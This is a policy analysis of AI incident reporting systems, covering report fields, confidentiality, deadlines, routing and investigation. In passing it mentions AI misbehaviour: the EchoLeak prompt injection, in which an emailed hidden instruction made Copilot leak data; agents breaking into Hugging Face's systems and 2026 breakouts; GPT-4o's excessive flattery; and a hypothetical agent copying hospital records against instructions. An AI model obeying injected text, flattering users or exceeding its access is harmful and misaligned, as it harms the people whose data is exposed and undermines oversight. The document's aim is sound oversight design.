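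Companies can easily attach a card they have already published. Unpublished details are more sensitive. A description of the training data could help a competitor or an author who wants to sue for copyright infringement, and a description of the system's defences could help an attacker. Some organisations would not have the documents. CSET's reporting duty covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, and a hospital that bought a chatbot probably has no datasheet to send.

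Even complete documents would often fail to explain a particular event. CSET compares them to nutrition labels. The label on a jar of peanut butter lists the ingredients but doesn't explain why that jar made somebody ill.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes several failures of this kind. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A model card written before the change could not have included it.

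A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, but even it wasn't certain. An outside investigator would have needed to know what had changed since the previous version, and a description of the finished model might not include that.

Ezell and colleagues therefore divide the information between the report itself and records that developers and deployers keep in case investigators ask for them.

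| In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|
| Links to public model and system cards | Full documentation and a log of changes for each version |
| The exact version of the model and system | Secure access to the same version, if the event is serious enough |
| Redacted activity logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete logs of inputs, outputs and the model's written reasoning |
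| Basic facts about the tools an agent could use | A record of what the agent did with each tool |

One of their examples is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public notices described the weakness but did not explain why Copilot obeyed the email. To find out, investigators would need the email, Copilot's logs and a record of how Microsoft had changed its defences. The model's written reasoning might help too, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer.

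This division suits a first report better than CSET's because it gives an agency the version number it needs to connect related events, and leaves most of the sensitive material with the company until somebody has a reason to examine it.

It depends on the company still having the logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The form could add another mandatory field in which the company confirms that it has saved the relevant logs.

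### Why American hospitals have no national total

CSET wrote in its first paper that "inconsistent data creates meaningless data." Its main example was the National Quality Forum's list of serious hospital events, which states had adapted differently.

The list was less widely shared than CSET's account suggests. The National Quality Forum's fact sheet *Variability of State Reporting of Adverse Events* covers 26 states and the District of Columbia. Of these 27 systems, five used the list exactly as written, nine modified it, and 13 had their own lists with none of its language, though some of those 13 may have used it as a starting point. Hospital reporting is therefore an example of states ignoring a common standard as well as altering one.

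*Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2008), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, shows that the same injury could appear in one state's data and not in another's. If a faulty medical device left a patient unable to use one hand for ten days, and the patient recovered before going home, New Jersey required a report because the loss of function lasted more than a week. Georgia did not, because the patient survived. New York required a report only if the injury was serious.

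Among the 18 states that supplied figures for all of 2006, the number of reported events ranged from 6 to 16,442. The state with the most reports may have asked hospitals to report more events, so its hospitals were not necessarily the most dangerous.

The contents of the reports differed too. Of the 26 states, 19 required information about the patient and only 17 required hospitals to submit the results of a root cause analysis, so two states could record the same kind of mistake and only one might learn why it happened. The inspector general concluded that the data were unsuitable for working out national figures or trends.

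The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) still describes the states' modified definitions as a significant barrier to national tracking. From January 2027, the two organisations will share an updated list of 28 events, with more than 100 pages of guidance on applying it, but the list does not bind the states.

A simple precaution would be to let regulators add fields to CSET's AI form for their own sectors, but not delete or redefine the common ones. A bank regulator could then ask for the size of a loan and keep its reports compatible with those from hospitals.

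Common fields would still not make every count comparable. Pennsylvania's hospitals all reported under the same state rules, but the quarter of hospitals with the highest reporting rates filed 36 to 302 reports per 1,000 patient-days, and the quarter with the lowest rates filed 0 to 8. State officials thought that hospitals might be interpreting or detecting events differently, and that their safety cultures and patients also varied.

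Pennsylvania's experience also shows why a form needs room for free text. The state received a near-miss report about a patient who almost died because some staff thought the colour of a wristband meant "do not resuscitate". It then warned hospitals about using colours to convey clinical information. Someone writing a menu of causes in advance would probably not have thought of wristbands.

### The form for one invented case

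Suppose a government department uses an AI system to check whether people still qualify for benefits. After an update on 1 June, the system wrongly stops payments to 1,200 people. Staff notice the problem on 17 June, which counts as day one for reporting, and restore the last payment on 22 June.

The table shows CSET's form filled in for this case. The first row comes from the OECD's form because CSET's nine components have no field for a plain account of what happened. CSET gives only a rough outline of a citizen's form, so the last column is one interpretation of it.

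| Field | Completed entry | On day one | On a citizen's short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | An AI eligibility check wrongly stopped benefits for 1,200 people | Known in outline | Yes |
| Type of event | Incident | Known | No |
| Type of harm | Economic, psychological and possibly a breach of rights | Economic harm known, the rest needs investigation | Yes, in the claimant's own words |
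| Mechanism: technical factors | The update treated one-off payments as monthly income | Needs investigation | No |
| Mechanism: other factors | Staff approved the system's decisions in batches without checking them | Needs investigation | No |
| Remediability | The department can repay benefits and late fees but cannot undo missed medical treatment | Needs investigation | No |
| Level of severity | Most people fell behind on bills, and 30 went without medicine | Needs investigation | Yes, as part of the description |
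| Distribution of harm | Seasonal workers lost payments most often | Needs investigation | No |
| Exposed population size | 1,200 | Estimated at 340, from complaints | No |
| Duration | Up to 21 days | Start known, end unknown | Yes, for that claimant |
| Frequency | One or two missed payments each | Estimated | No |
| Optionality | Claimants could appeal but could not opt out | Known | No |
| Technical information | Exact version of the system, with the supplier's model card and datasheet | Version known, documents must come from the supplier | The system's name, if the claimant knows it |
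| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, dates, place, reporter, and the rule that staff must check each decision | Mostly known | Dates, place and reporter |
| Entities and individuals | The department, the supplier and 1,200 claimants | Organisations known, full list of claimants needs investigation | The department's name |
| Incident response | The department paused the system on 17 June and restored payments by 22 June | Pause known, the rest comes later | No |
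| Ethical impact | An assessment of fairness and the right to appeal | Needs investigation | No |

On day one the department knows enough for officials to judge whether the case is urgent, but it does not know the cause. If the form required every field immediately, staff would have to guess. They might correctly blame the update but miss that nobody was checking the decisions.

Sidhu and colleagues mention that reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would be useful for the whole form. Without them, a researcher who saw the number of victims rise from 340 to 1,200 could not tell whether the error had affected more people or the department had finished counting.

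The case also shows why each field needs a precise definition. The "end date" could be 17 June, when the department paused the system, 22 June, when it restored the last payment, or the day in August when it refunded the last late fee. Sidhu and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the European Commission's template and note that the template focuses on harm to users. The users of this system were the department's staff, so a form that counted only harmed users could record that no one was harmed.

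It is also unclear whether this is one incident or 1,200. Sidhu and colleagues list the question among their open problems, and the answer could greatly change a national total. The most practical rule is probably to count each underlying fault as one incident and record the number of people affected separately. Officials would then need to recognise when several reports concerned the same fault. If 40 claimants wrote in, officials could use the department's name and the dates to match their accounts to the department's own report, so the short form should require both.

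A claimant may not know that AI was involved, since the letter might say only that payments had stopped. The short form should therefore accept "don't know" as an answer about the AI system. The claimant's account would still be useful, because the department's records show who missed a payment but not who went without medicine as a result.

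## Protecting reporters and the information they give

A detailed report can harm the person or company that files it. Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that one of its agents copied patient records from a hospital's network during a test. Her managers might dismiss her if she tells the government. If the company files the report itself, attackers could learn how the agent got in, a regulator could fine the company, and the patients could sue. Designers often promise "confidentiality" as if it dealt with all of these dangers, but it can mean any of four protections:

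- **hiding the reporter's identity**, so that nobody outside the agency knows who wrote the report
- **restricting access to technical details**, so that attackers and competitors cannot read them
- **barring use of the report in enforcement or court**, so that regulators and claimants cannot use it against the company
- **forbidding retaliation**, so that an employer cannot punish an employee for reporting

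A company can have one of these protections without the others. The patients' lawyers could still demand the report if the engineer's name were hidden, and keeping the report out of court would not prevent her managers from dismissing her.

Aviation's ASRS protects reporters in several ways. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina describes accidentally flying into the corner of controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, so "remain clear" sounded like permission to enter. ASRS kept Accascina's identity secret, and filing promptly brought limited immunity for an accidental violation, without which the report would have amounted to a confession.

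### The AIIRH's terms

Croxton and colleagues propose the most complete set of protections of any published design. Robusto writes that establishing the AIIRH by statute would allow strict guarantees of confidentiality and cybersecurity.

Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Only government agencies could see an AI system's sensitive specifications, while the public would get less detailed data. The specifications could leave the hub, because its staff could share credible threats with the leaders of several departments, including Defense and Homeland Security.

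A contributor would let the hub pass on a redacted version of its report without naming the source, and in return would get earlier or fuller access to other reports.

A report detailed enough to be useful to other companies may also let them recognise the developer. But if the hub removes everything that might identify the developer, they may learn only that an agent somewhere entered a network it should not have. Companies would also need to know whether exchanging safety information with competitors could breach antitrust law, a question Wei and Heim think policymakers should consider.

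ASRS has no such privilege for members. As Accascina points out, its database and bulletins are open to every pilot. A small company that builds on an open model may have no incident to contribute to the AIIRH, yet it could make a mistake that a large laboratory has already reported. The hub could give contributors earlier access but eventually publish the lessons for everyone, so that such companies could learn from them too.

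Croxton and colleagues suggest copying the whistleblower protections for employees in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Employers could not stop employees from disclosing an AI incident to the appropriate government body, or retaliate against them for doing so. The ban on stopping disclosure was prompted by reports that OpenAI had used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company. Robusto would extend the protection to former employees.

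Employees need a ban on retaliation even if the hub never reveals their names. If only three people knew about the hospital breach, the engineer's managers could probably guess who reported it. But a ban mainly helps after the harm is done, since she might have to lose her job and then prove that reporting was the reason. Secrecy and a ban therefore protect reporters better together than either does alone.

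Croxton and colleagues' package is weakest on enforcement and lawsuits, where it offers only unspecified steps to minimise retribution. These steps are for organisations that report voluntarily, not companies whose own staff blew the whistle. The distinction makes sense, because a company that hid a breach has not earned leniency. But if the company learned that an employee was about to report the breach, it could quickly file its own report and claim the protection. A rule could prevent this by protecting only companies that report before the agency hears from somebody else.

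### What the other designs offer

CSET recognises that reports may contain sensitive information but does not propose a rule for protecting it. In a 2024 paper, CSET says that a standard form should accommodate privacy concerns in particular industries. It also warns that automatic data collection could expose proprietary information, a risk it says policymakers should address "to avoid pushback from companies". The paper does not cover hiding reporters' identities, limiting the legal use of reports or preventing retaliation. The form in Dixon and Frase's 2025 paper has a field for the reporter, but CSET's summary of the paper mentions no protections.

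The summary of Shaffer Shane's paper for CLTR also mentions none of the four. It recommends that DSIT consult experts on the incentives a working system would need, which could include protections. The Future Society discussed lawsuits in its Bloomberg Government interview but did not mention specific protections.

| Protection | AIIRH | CSET | CLTR (summary) | The Future Society (interview) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
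| Hiding identity | Only hub staff know the name, if the contributor wishes | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Restricting technical details | Sensitive specifications stay within government | Raises the concern but proposes no rule | Silent | Silent |
| Barring use in enforcement or court | Unspecified steps to minimise retribution | Silent | Silent | Proposes no bar, but expects a good system to reduce the risk of lawsuits |
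| Forbidding retaliation | Whistleblower protection for current and former employees | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Leaving out a protection could weaken a design, though an institute that doesn't mention one may not oppose it. CSET and The Future Society both rely on voluntary reports for incidents outside the legal duties they propose, and companies will want to know the terms before they report voluntarily. Shaffer Shane's plan begins with the government's own use of AI, so the first reporters might be civil servants whose reports embarrass their department. They would have as much reason to fear retaliation as an engineer at an AI company.

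### The evidence on fear, and the cost of anonymity

Wei and Heim find that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers by Harper and Helmreich, which they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. (Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other.)

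That figure measures what doctors said they would do, not what they did once they had the protection. Patients can also sue doctors personally, whereas people harmed by an AI system would normally sue a company. The survey is therefore a better guide to how a company's lawyers might react than to how the engineer would.

Wei and Heim cite a finding by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods that fear of lawsuits may also lead firms to keep fewer records. Even if the law required the company to report the hospital breach, it might be unable to explain the cause because its lawyers had told the engineers not to write it up.

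Fear of being identified is a major reason individuals do not report incidents. It may also distort the data, because people who cannot report confidentially withhold some kinds of incident more than others.

Wei and Heim note that anonymity can make reports less reliable and follow-up difficult or impossible. If an anonymous report said only that an agent had copied patient records, officials could not ask which hospital was affected, so they could not warn it. They also could not easily tell whether two similar reports came from two witnesses or from one person writing twice. Fear also persists among people using anonymous systems.

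The AIIRH's confidential option is a reasonable compromise, since staff could contact the engineer without telling anyone else who she was. They could delete her name once they had no more questions, so that nobody could leak it later. Before deleting it, they would need to give her a receipt, because she might have to prove in a retaliation case that she had made the report.

Anonymity is harder to justify for companies with a legal duty to report, because an agency cannot check whether a company has complied without knowing who wrote each report. Most of the mandatory systems for organisations that Wei and Heim examined appear to be open or confidential. Members of the public have no legal duty to report and may have little to add after their first report, so letting them report anonymously would have fewer drawbacks.

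### Do reports invite lawsuits?

In the same Bloomberg Government article, Caroline Jeanmarie, The Future Society's director of US AI governance, disputes Thierer's warning about lawsuits. She thinks a properly designed system would reduce the risk of litigation because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. She says a company that took part in safety monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have "documented evidence of due diligence".

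A report can help or hurt a company's legal position, depending on what the company does next. Suppose a company reports in March that its AI agent sometimes ignores an instruction to leave a hospital's patient records alone. If it fixes the fault in April, the report helps to show that it was careful. If it does nothing and the agent copies another hospital's records in June, the report proves that the company knew about the danger. Exposing careless companies may be good policy, but the company's lawyers have to decide whether to report before they know how quickly the engineers will find a fix.

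Jeanmarie also overstates how much a company has to prove. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must show that the company was careless, so a company with few records may benefit from the claimant's lack of evidence. In some product liability cases, the main question is whether the product was defective, so even a careful company can lose.

McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, worries mainly about product liability. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* points out that a claim for damages requires a harm, and an incident record is by definition a record of harm. A frank account of what went wrong would make future systems safer, but it is also the evidence a claimant's lawyers would most like to find. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. McGregor thinks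 courts may come to treat AI systems as products in the same way.

McGregor's judgement supports Thierer's view of the incentives. It is only one practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but McGregor has spent eight years hoping that companies would share incidents, and the judgement fits the research on firms that document less.

McGregor concludes that companies should still collect incidents internally, and that their lawyers should turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. After the hospital breach, for instance, the lawyers might tell engineers that every agent needs a person's approval before it opens a medical database. This would give the engineers a useful rule in a document that is less damaging to the company.

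This could make the company's own products safer but would do little for a national reporting system, because another developer reading the new rule would not learn how the agent got into the network or why the existing safeguards failed. Companies might follow McGregor's advice and still have nothing they were willing to send to the government. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, where sharing is already normal and the politics are easier.

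Thierer is therefore probably right about the risk under current law, and Jeanmarie is right that good design could reduce it. The obvious option is a legal shield for reports, but a broad shield could deprive injured people of evidence. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. A narrower shield would protect the report itself but let claimants prove the same facts from other sources.

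Legal protection for companies may also be unpopular. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, especially after the breakouts of 2026. Flores adds that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without a report, whereas the public knew nothing about the AI breakouts until the companies chose to disclose them. This difference makes immunity look more generous, because an AI company might receive it for an event that nobody could otherwise prove. But it also makes voluntary reports more valuable, since the government has fewer other ways to learn of incidents.

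### What a statute would have to say

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) could override even a sincere promise of secrecy. It lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. If a journalist asked NIST for every report about an AI agent entering a hospital network, NIST could not refuse just because the hub's staff had promised confidentiality.

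Existing disclosure exemptions cover trade secrets, confidential business information and personal privacy. But officials would have to decide which parts of each report qualified, and a journalist who requested the report could challenge those decisions in court, so a company could not be sure in advance what would stay secret.

Congress can remove much of this uncertainty, because FOIA also exempts information that another statute protects. Statutes enacted since 2009 must explicitly cite that exemption to qualify. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, does so. It would require developers of designated models to report dangerous behaviour and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, and it contains much of the legal protection that the institutes' designs lack.

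| Subject | What the bill would do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public records requests | Exempt reports from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws | The Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about certain reports |
| Trade secrets and legal privilege | Preserve them when a company submits a report | Information that was never secret or privileged |
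| Lawsuits | Keep reports out of discovery and evidence in cases against the developer | Records that the company made for any other purpose |
| Enforcement | Stop governments from using the information to regulate or penalise the developer | Agencies may use it to prevent risks to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty |
| Sharing between agencies | Apply the same restrictions to every agency that receives the information | The developer does not control which agencies receive it |
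| Employees | Nothing | An engineer whose employer retaliates |

A statute needs to exempt incident reports from FOIA and also bar their use in legal proceedings. The exemption stops a journalist from obtaining a report through a records request, but it would not necessarily stop patients' lawyers from demanding a copy from the company in court.

The bill's bar on evidence is fairly narrow. It covers the report and anything the company created solely to prepare it, and the company remains liable if claimants can prove their case from independent information. The patients could therefore still ask for the agent's logs and the engineers' own analysis of the breach, so there would still be an incentive not to write that analysis down.

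The bar would also weaken Jeanmarie's argument. Read literally, the bar excludes the report from any case against the developer, whichever side wants to use it. A developer that had reported promptly could show the court its improvements but perhaps not the report itself. Congress could fix this by letting developers waive the protection, although they might then disclose only the reports that made them look good.

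The exception for national security and public safety may worry developers more. The Commerce Department, which has already blocked two Anthropic models, would receive the reports, and officials could argue that blocking another model was risk prevention, not regulation. Some exception is necessary because the government must be able to act if it learns of an imminent attack. But Congress could limit the exception to urgent threats and specify which measures officials may take.

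How much a confidentiality clause protects depends on its wording. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require officials to withhold notices to the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission "without discretion". It would also protect information derived from a notice that would reveal the notice's substance. A similar clause for AI incidents would cover an official's summary of the hospital breach as well as the company's report.

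A draft provision for the Defense Department offers weaker protection. According to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, it would protect a contractor that reported in good faith only from adverse contract action taken "on the basis of that report alone". If the report led officials to investigate, they might still be able to penalise the contractor for what they found.

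The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the proposal closest to the AIIRH, has no such protections. It would have NIST develop a national database of voluntarily reported AI flaws. It would require NIST to consider policies on sharing and publishing them, but it would not exempt reports from FOIA, limit their use in court or protect employees. Companies would have to rely on the existing exemptions, leaving the uncertainty that Croxton and colleagues wanted a statute to remove.

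Britain would face a similar problem, because its Freedom of Information Act applies to DSIT. Parliament could prohibit officials from disclosing confidential reports, which would exempt the reports from that act. The prohibition would need to allow for Shaffer Shane's suggestion that the government might publish reports about its own AI systems. A law could allow publication and still protect reporters by keeping confidential the name of a civil servant who noticed an error, but not the name of the department that made it.

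## Acting on a report: deadlines, routing, investigation and publication

Legal protection may persuade a company to report an incident, but the report can prevent further harm only if someone acts on it. If an AI agent has copied one hospital's patient records, someone has to read the report in time, find out how the agent got in, and tell other hospitals and developers what to change. The published designs cover these steps very unevenly.

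### Deadlines

CSET would require companies to report covered incidents "in a timely manner" but sets no specific deadline. This is odd because CSET praises US cyber rules for their specific time limits, such as 36 hours for banks and 72 for credit unions. Lawmakers have set specific deadlines for AI incidents. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act generally allows 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and disrupted infrastructure.

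Ortega based his 24-hour limit on reporting rules in other dangerous industries. Laboratories have 24 hours to tell the US National Institutes of Health that an engineered organism has escaped containment. Airlines must tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) about an accident immediately. Nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on how serious it is.

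The nuclear rule looks like the best model for AI because its deadlines vary with urgency. Ortega's regime covers any event that weakens a claim in a company's national security case, which might be an attack on the electricity grid or a surprising test result. The grid operator needs warning of an attack within the hour, but the test result could probably wait a few days.

A short deadline also helps only if officials can act on what they learn. On 11 September 2001, the FAA shut down US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation. If an AI agency had nobody on duty at weekends, a 24-hour rule would take engineers away from the problem to write a report that nobody would read until Monday.

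### A short notice first, the full account later

Speed and accuracy conflict, so Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to report severe incidents in stages. A company would send a short notice soon after discovering an incident, then amend the notice as it investigates. This would let officials decide whether they need to respond without making the company guess at causes. Civilian federal agencies already do something similar for cyber incidents. CSET notes that their guidelines moved root cause analysis to the end of the process so that agencies could report incidents sooner.

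The first notice in Ortega's design would cover only the events leading up to the incident, its effects, and the company's response. Companies could email it to an address that officials monitor around the clock, or call a 24-hour emergency line. Each company and the agency would also name a contact person in advance. This arrangement would have helped in the Medicare case, in which OpenAI's warning went to a general public inbox.

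The later amendments matter because early explanations are often wrong. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how Chinese state-backed hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud in May 2023. That September, Microsoft published an explanation that misidentified the cause. If an agency had closed the case based on that explanation, its record would have been wrong.

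A phased duty therefore needs a second deadline, for a fuller account, and a rule that companies may correct honest mistakes without penalty. Otherwise, companies may write first notices so cautiously that officials learn nothing from them. Nuclear operators also have to send updates during an emergency, including whether their protective measures are working. An AI company could do the same while an agent was still active in another organization's network.

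### When the clock starts

A deadline is of little use unless the rule specifies which event it runs from. The table shows how much this matters by applying three possible rules to the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

| The clock starts when | Start date in the Philadelphia case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | July | The company can miss the deadline before it knows anything is wrong |
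| An employee notices the event | Late September | A company that monitors its systems badly gets more time |
| The company decides that the event is reportable | Whenever its lawyers finish | The company can gain time by continuing to deliberate |

Ortega's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, which is fair to companies but gives them a reason not to look. He leaves open how actively they should search, for example by monitoring chat logs. Without some duty to monitor, a 24-hour limit would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed the tip.

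An incident's discovery is also hard to date when two companies each know only part of what happened. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with its usual safety filters switched off.

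A 72-hour deadline counted from Hugging Face's announcement would have passed two days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI might have met the deadline if it were counted only from when the company realised that its own agents were involved. The deadline should probably run from when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect that its system played a part. A duty to report on suspicion is less burdensome when the first notice is short and the company can withdraw it.

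### Sending the report to someone who can use it

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which also published the AIIRH proposal, has a detailed plan for routing. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* divides the work among finders, who discover a dangerous capability, a coordinator, who sorts the reports, and defenders, who can do something about the danger. One of its examples works like this:

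1. A company discovers during development that its model can find and exploit software weaknesses in simulated computer systems without human help.
2. The company worries that someone could use the model against critical infrastructure, and reports it to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads the working group on cyber threats.
4. CISA confirms that the model can find certain weaknesses in some older systems. It then pays the developer and infrastructure companies to use the model to find those weaknesses regularly, so that the companies can fix them.

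The model has not harmed anyone, so the report describes a hazard. FAS presents the system as a complement to incident reporting, meant to prevent the worst incidents, but a coordinator could sort incident reports the same way.

Each working group would deal with one type of risk and would include agencies, companies and civil society. There would be groups for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, for manipulation, and for models that escape control. The Department of Energy might lead on nuclear weapons, for example. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would take over responsibility for the response.

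The main advantage is that every report would have a group responsible for it. FAS argues that nobody in government is clearly responsible for responding to particular AI threats, so officials could lose time deciding who is in charge. But all the groups deal with dangerous capabilities, so FAS's coordinator would have nowhere obvious to send a report about a system that wrongly stops people's benefits. A general reporting system would need more groups, perhaps led by the agencies that already oversee health, housing and finance.

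FAS's choice of coordinator is also harder to justify now. It chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, partly because President Biden's executive order already required companies to report dangerous capabilities there. That order no longer applies. The bureau also administers export controls like those that Commerce used against Anthropic, so a laboratory might hesitate to report problems to it voluntarily.

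Wei and Heim describe systems with several tiers, in which local bodies deal with limited problems and pass on only what others could learn from, so a coordinator does not need to send every report to Washington's most senior experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. For AI, a hospital regulator might handle a chatbot that one hospital had set up badly, but report a fault in the underlying model to the coordinator, since banks might be using the same model.

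Some incidents will never reach the coordinator because nobody realises that AI was involved. Egan and colleagues warn that AI's involvement may often be unclear after a cyberattack or a biological incident. Agencies that investigate such events would need to ask about AI routinely, or the coordinator will see only the cases that somebody has already linked to AI.

### Containing an emergency

In September 2025 CLTR, which had published Shaffer Shane's plan the year before, made recommendations on what the UK government could do during an AI emergency. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises them. CLTR argued that the government lacked the powers it would need in a crisis and depended on voluntary commitments from companies, which it called "imperfect and fragile". It wanted an expected AI bill to let the government demand information from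 AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents so that the government could respond quickly.

These powers would make a fast report much more useful. If an agent were spreading through hospital networks, officials could order its developer to shut it down instead of asking. But restricting a popular model could disrupt hospitals that rely on it for ordinary work. Parliament would need to specify who could declare an emergency, how long the restrictions could last, and which users could keep their access.

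Egan and colleagues concentrate on preparation. CISA has playbooks that tell federal agencies how to respond to cyber incidents, and the administration's AI Action Plan calls for versions that cover AI. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to help write them, because the companies will probably be among the first to detect an incident. They also want the playbooks to distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that endanger infrastructure or national security. A bank may need different help if its chatbot has been hacked than if it has malfunctioned.

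They also recommend regular exercises in which officials and companies rehearse responding to an incident. CISA ran two in 2024. Participants in the first included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the exercises shaped a January 2025 playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security. This is evidence that rehearsals lead to better-informed guidance, but it doesn't yet show that they improve the response to an incident. CLTR also wants regular tests involving the leading AI companies.

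Ortega would have his proposed agency coordinate containment. Apollo Research (2025), the AI safety organisation where Ortega works, gives the example of a developer who discovers that someone is using its model to help make a biological weapon. The agency would then bring together government experts on AI, biological weapons and pandemics. Some incidents will also need foreign help. Egan and colleagues want the United States to agree on response practices with allies and to discuss them with China, in talks that include academics and companies as well as officials.

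### Finding the cause

CSET models its proposed investigation agency largely on the NTSB. The agency would investigate significant AI incidents, but CSET leaves the definition of "significant" to later work. NTSB investigators visit crash sites, read flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff. The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations, so it publishes a "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements and argues for them before state legislatures and professional associations.

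Regulators can then turn lessons from accidents into rules. After Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed, for example, the FAA raised the minimum flying experience for airline co-pilots to 1,500 hours. Wei and Heim say companies are more willing to take part in NTSB investigations because the agency has no regulatory power, is insulated from politics, and gives participants access to information about the accident.

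The US government has already tried something similar for cybersecurity, with mixed results. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, had up to 20 part-time members from federal agencies and technology companies. In April 2024 it published a report blaming the Microsoft breach on a series of avoidable errors and an "inadequate" security culture. The report held Microsoft publicly responsible in a way that the company's own management had not.

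But the board completed only three major investigations. When it began to examine Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, companies became reluctant to share information, and the board had no power to compel them. Its criticism of Microsoft may have made other companies more wary, although Egan and colleagues emphasise the board's lack of legal powers and resources. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025.

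The proposed AI Security Review Board would have full-time members, clear rules for choosing cases, and the power to subpoena information. Companies that cooperated would get some protection from liability. These changes address the old board's main weaknesses, but a subpoena can only produce records that exist. Some members would still come from industry, so the board would also need rules to stop them from investigating their employers or their employers' competitors.

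### Recorders for AI systems

To make sure that records exist, CSET suggests exploring an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, which could automatically save information about a system's surroundings and a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident. CSET also says developers should have to design their systems to support investigations. The recordings would supplement written reports, which would still have to explain what happened to the people affected.

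After the hospital breach, a recorder might show which version of the agent was running, what instructions it had received, and every command it sent to the hospital's network. It probably would not show why the agent copied the records. Ortega points out that no existing tool can reliably explain an AI system's output by examining its internal workings.

Investigators would instead have to experiment. With a recording and access to the same model, they could replay the event, change one instruction at a time, and see which change stopped the agent from breaking in. They would need to repeat each test because a model may behave differently each time. Companies would also have to keep old versions of their models available, since a recording would be much less useful without the model.

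A recorder could expose trade secrets, as CSET points out, and one in a hospital chatbot would also store what patients told it. Recording only during an incident would reduce these risks, but the system would then have to recognise the incident as it began. Keeping everything for a short period, and saving it if someone reports a problem, may be a reasonable compromise. The period would have to be long enough to allow for delays such as the roughly two months Anthropic took to notice the Philadelphia tip.

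### Advice or orders

The AIIRH and Ortega's regime differ most in what happens after officials understand a problem. The AIIRH could not demand logs from a company that stopped answering its questions, or make anyone fix a fault.

Ortega's agency could demand documents, activity logs and access to the AI system, including some of its internal workings. It could then order all relevant companies, not just the one that reported the incident, to improve their security.

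Ortega illustrates this with an invented case. A company finds that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to electricity grid employees, and telephones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid operator. Twenty days after the report, after the danger has passed, the agency begins a full investigation and discovers that the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's safety filter. The agency then orders companies to assess the risk of such emails and to test their models against similar tricks before release.

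One company's report would thus protect its competitors' customers. The AIIRH could achieve this only by persuading the competitors to act. Nuclear regulators have used similar powers. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry power plant led to new fire safety rules in 1980, and after the Three Mile Island accident the regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

But those rules took years in one case, and AI models change every few months. A binding order based on one filter might be obsolete, or even harmful, by the time companies had complied. Wei and Heim also point out that AI safety failures are often probabilistic, which makes them harder to fix than ordinary software weaknesses. An agency could order a company to make its agent less likely to break into networks, but would need a way to measure whether the company had succeeded. Ortega does not settle whether the government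 would have enough technical skill for this, or which incidents it should investigate.

### What to publish and what to keep

The designs' plans for publication are much thinner than their plans for collecting information.

| Design | What it would publish or share | What it would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Lessons from investigations, to inform companies, policymakers and the public | No specific rule |
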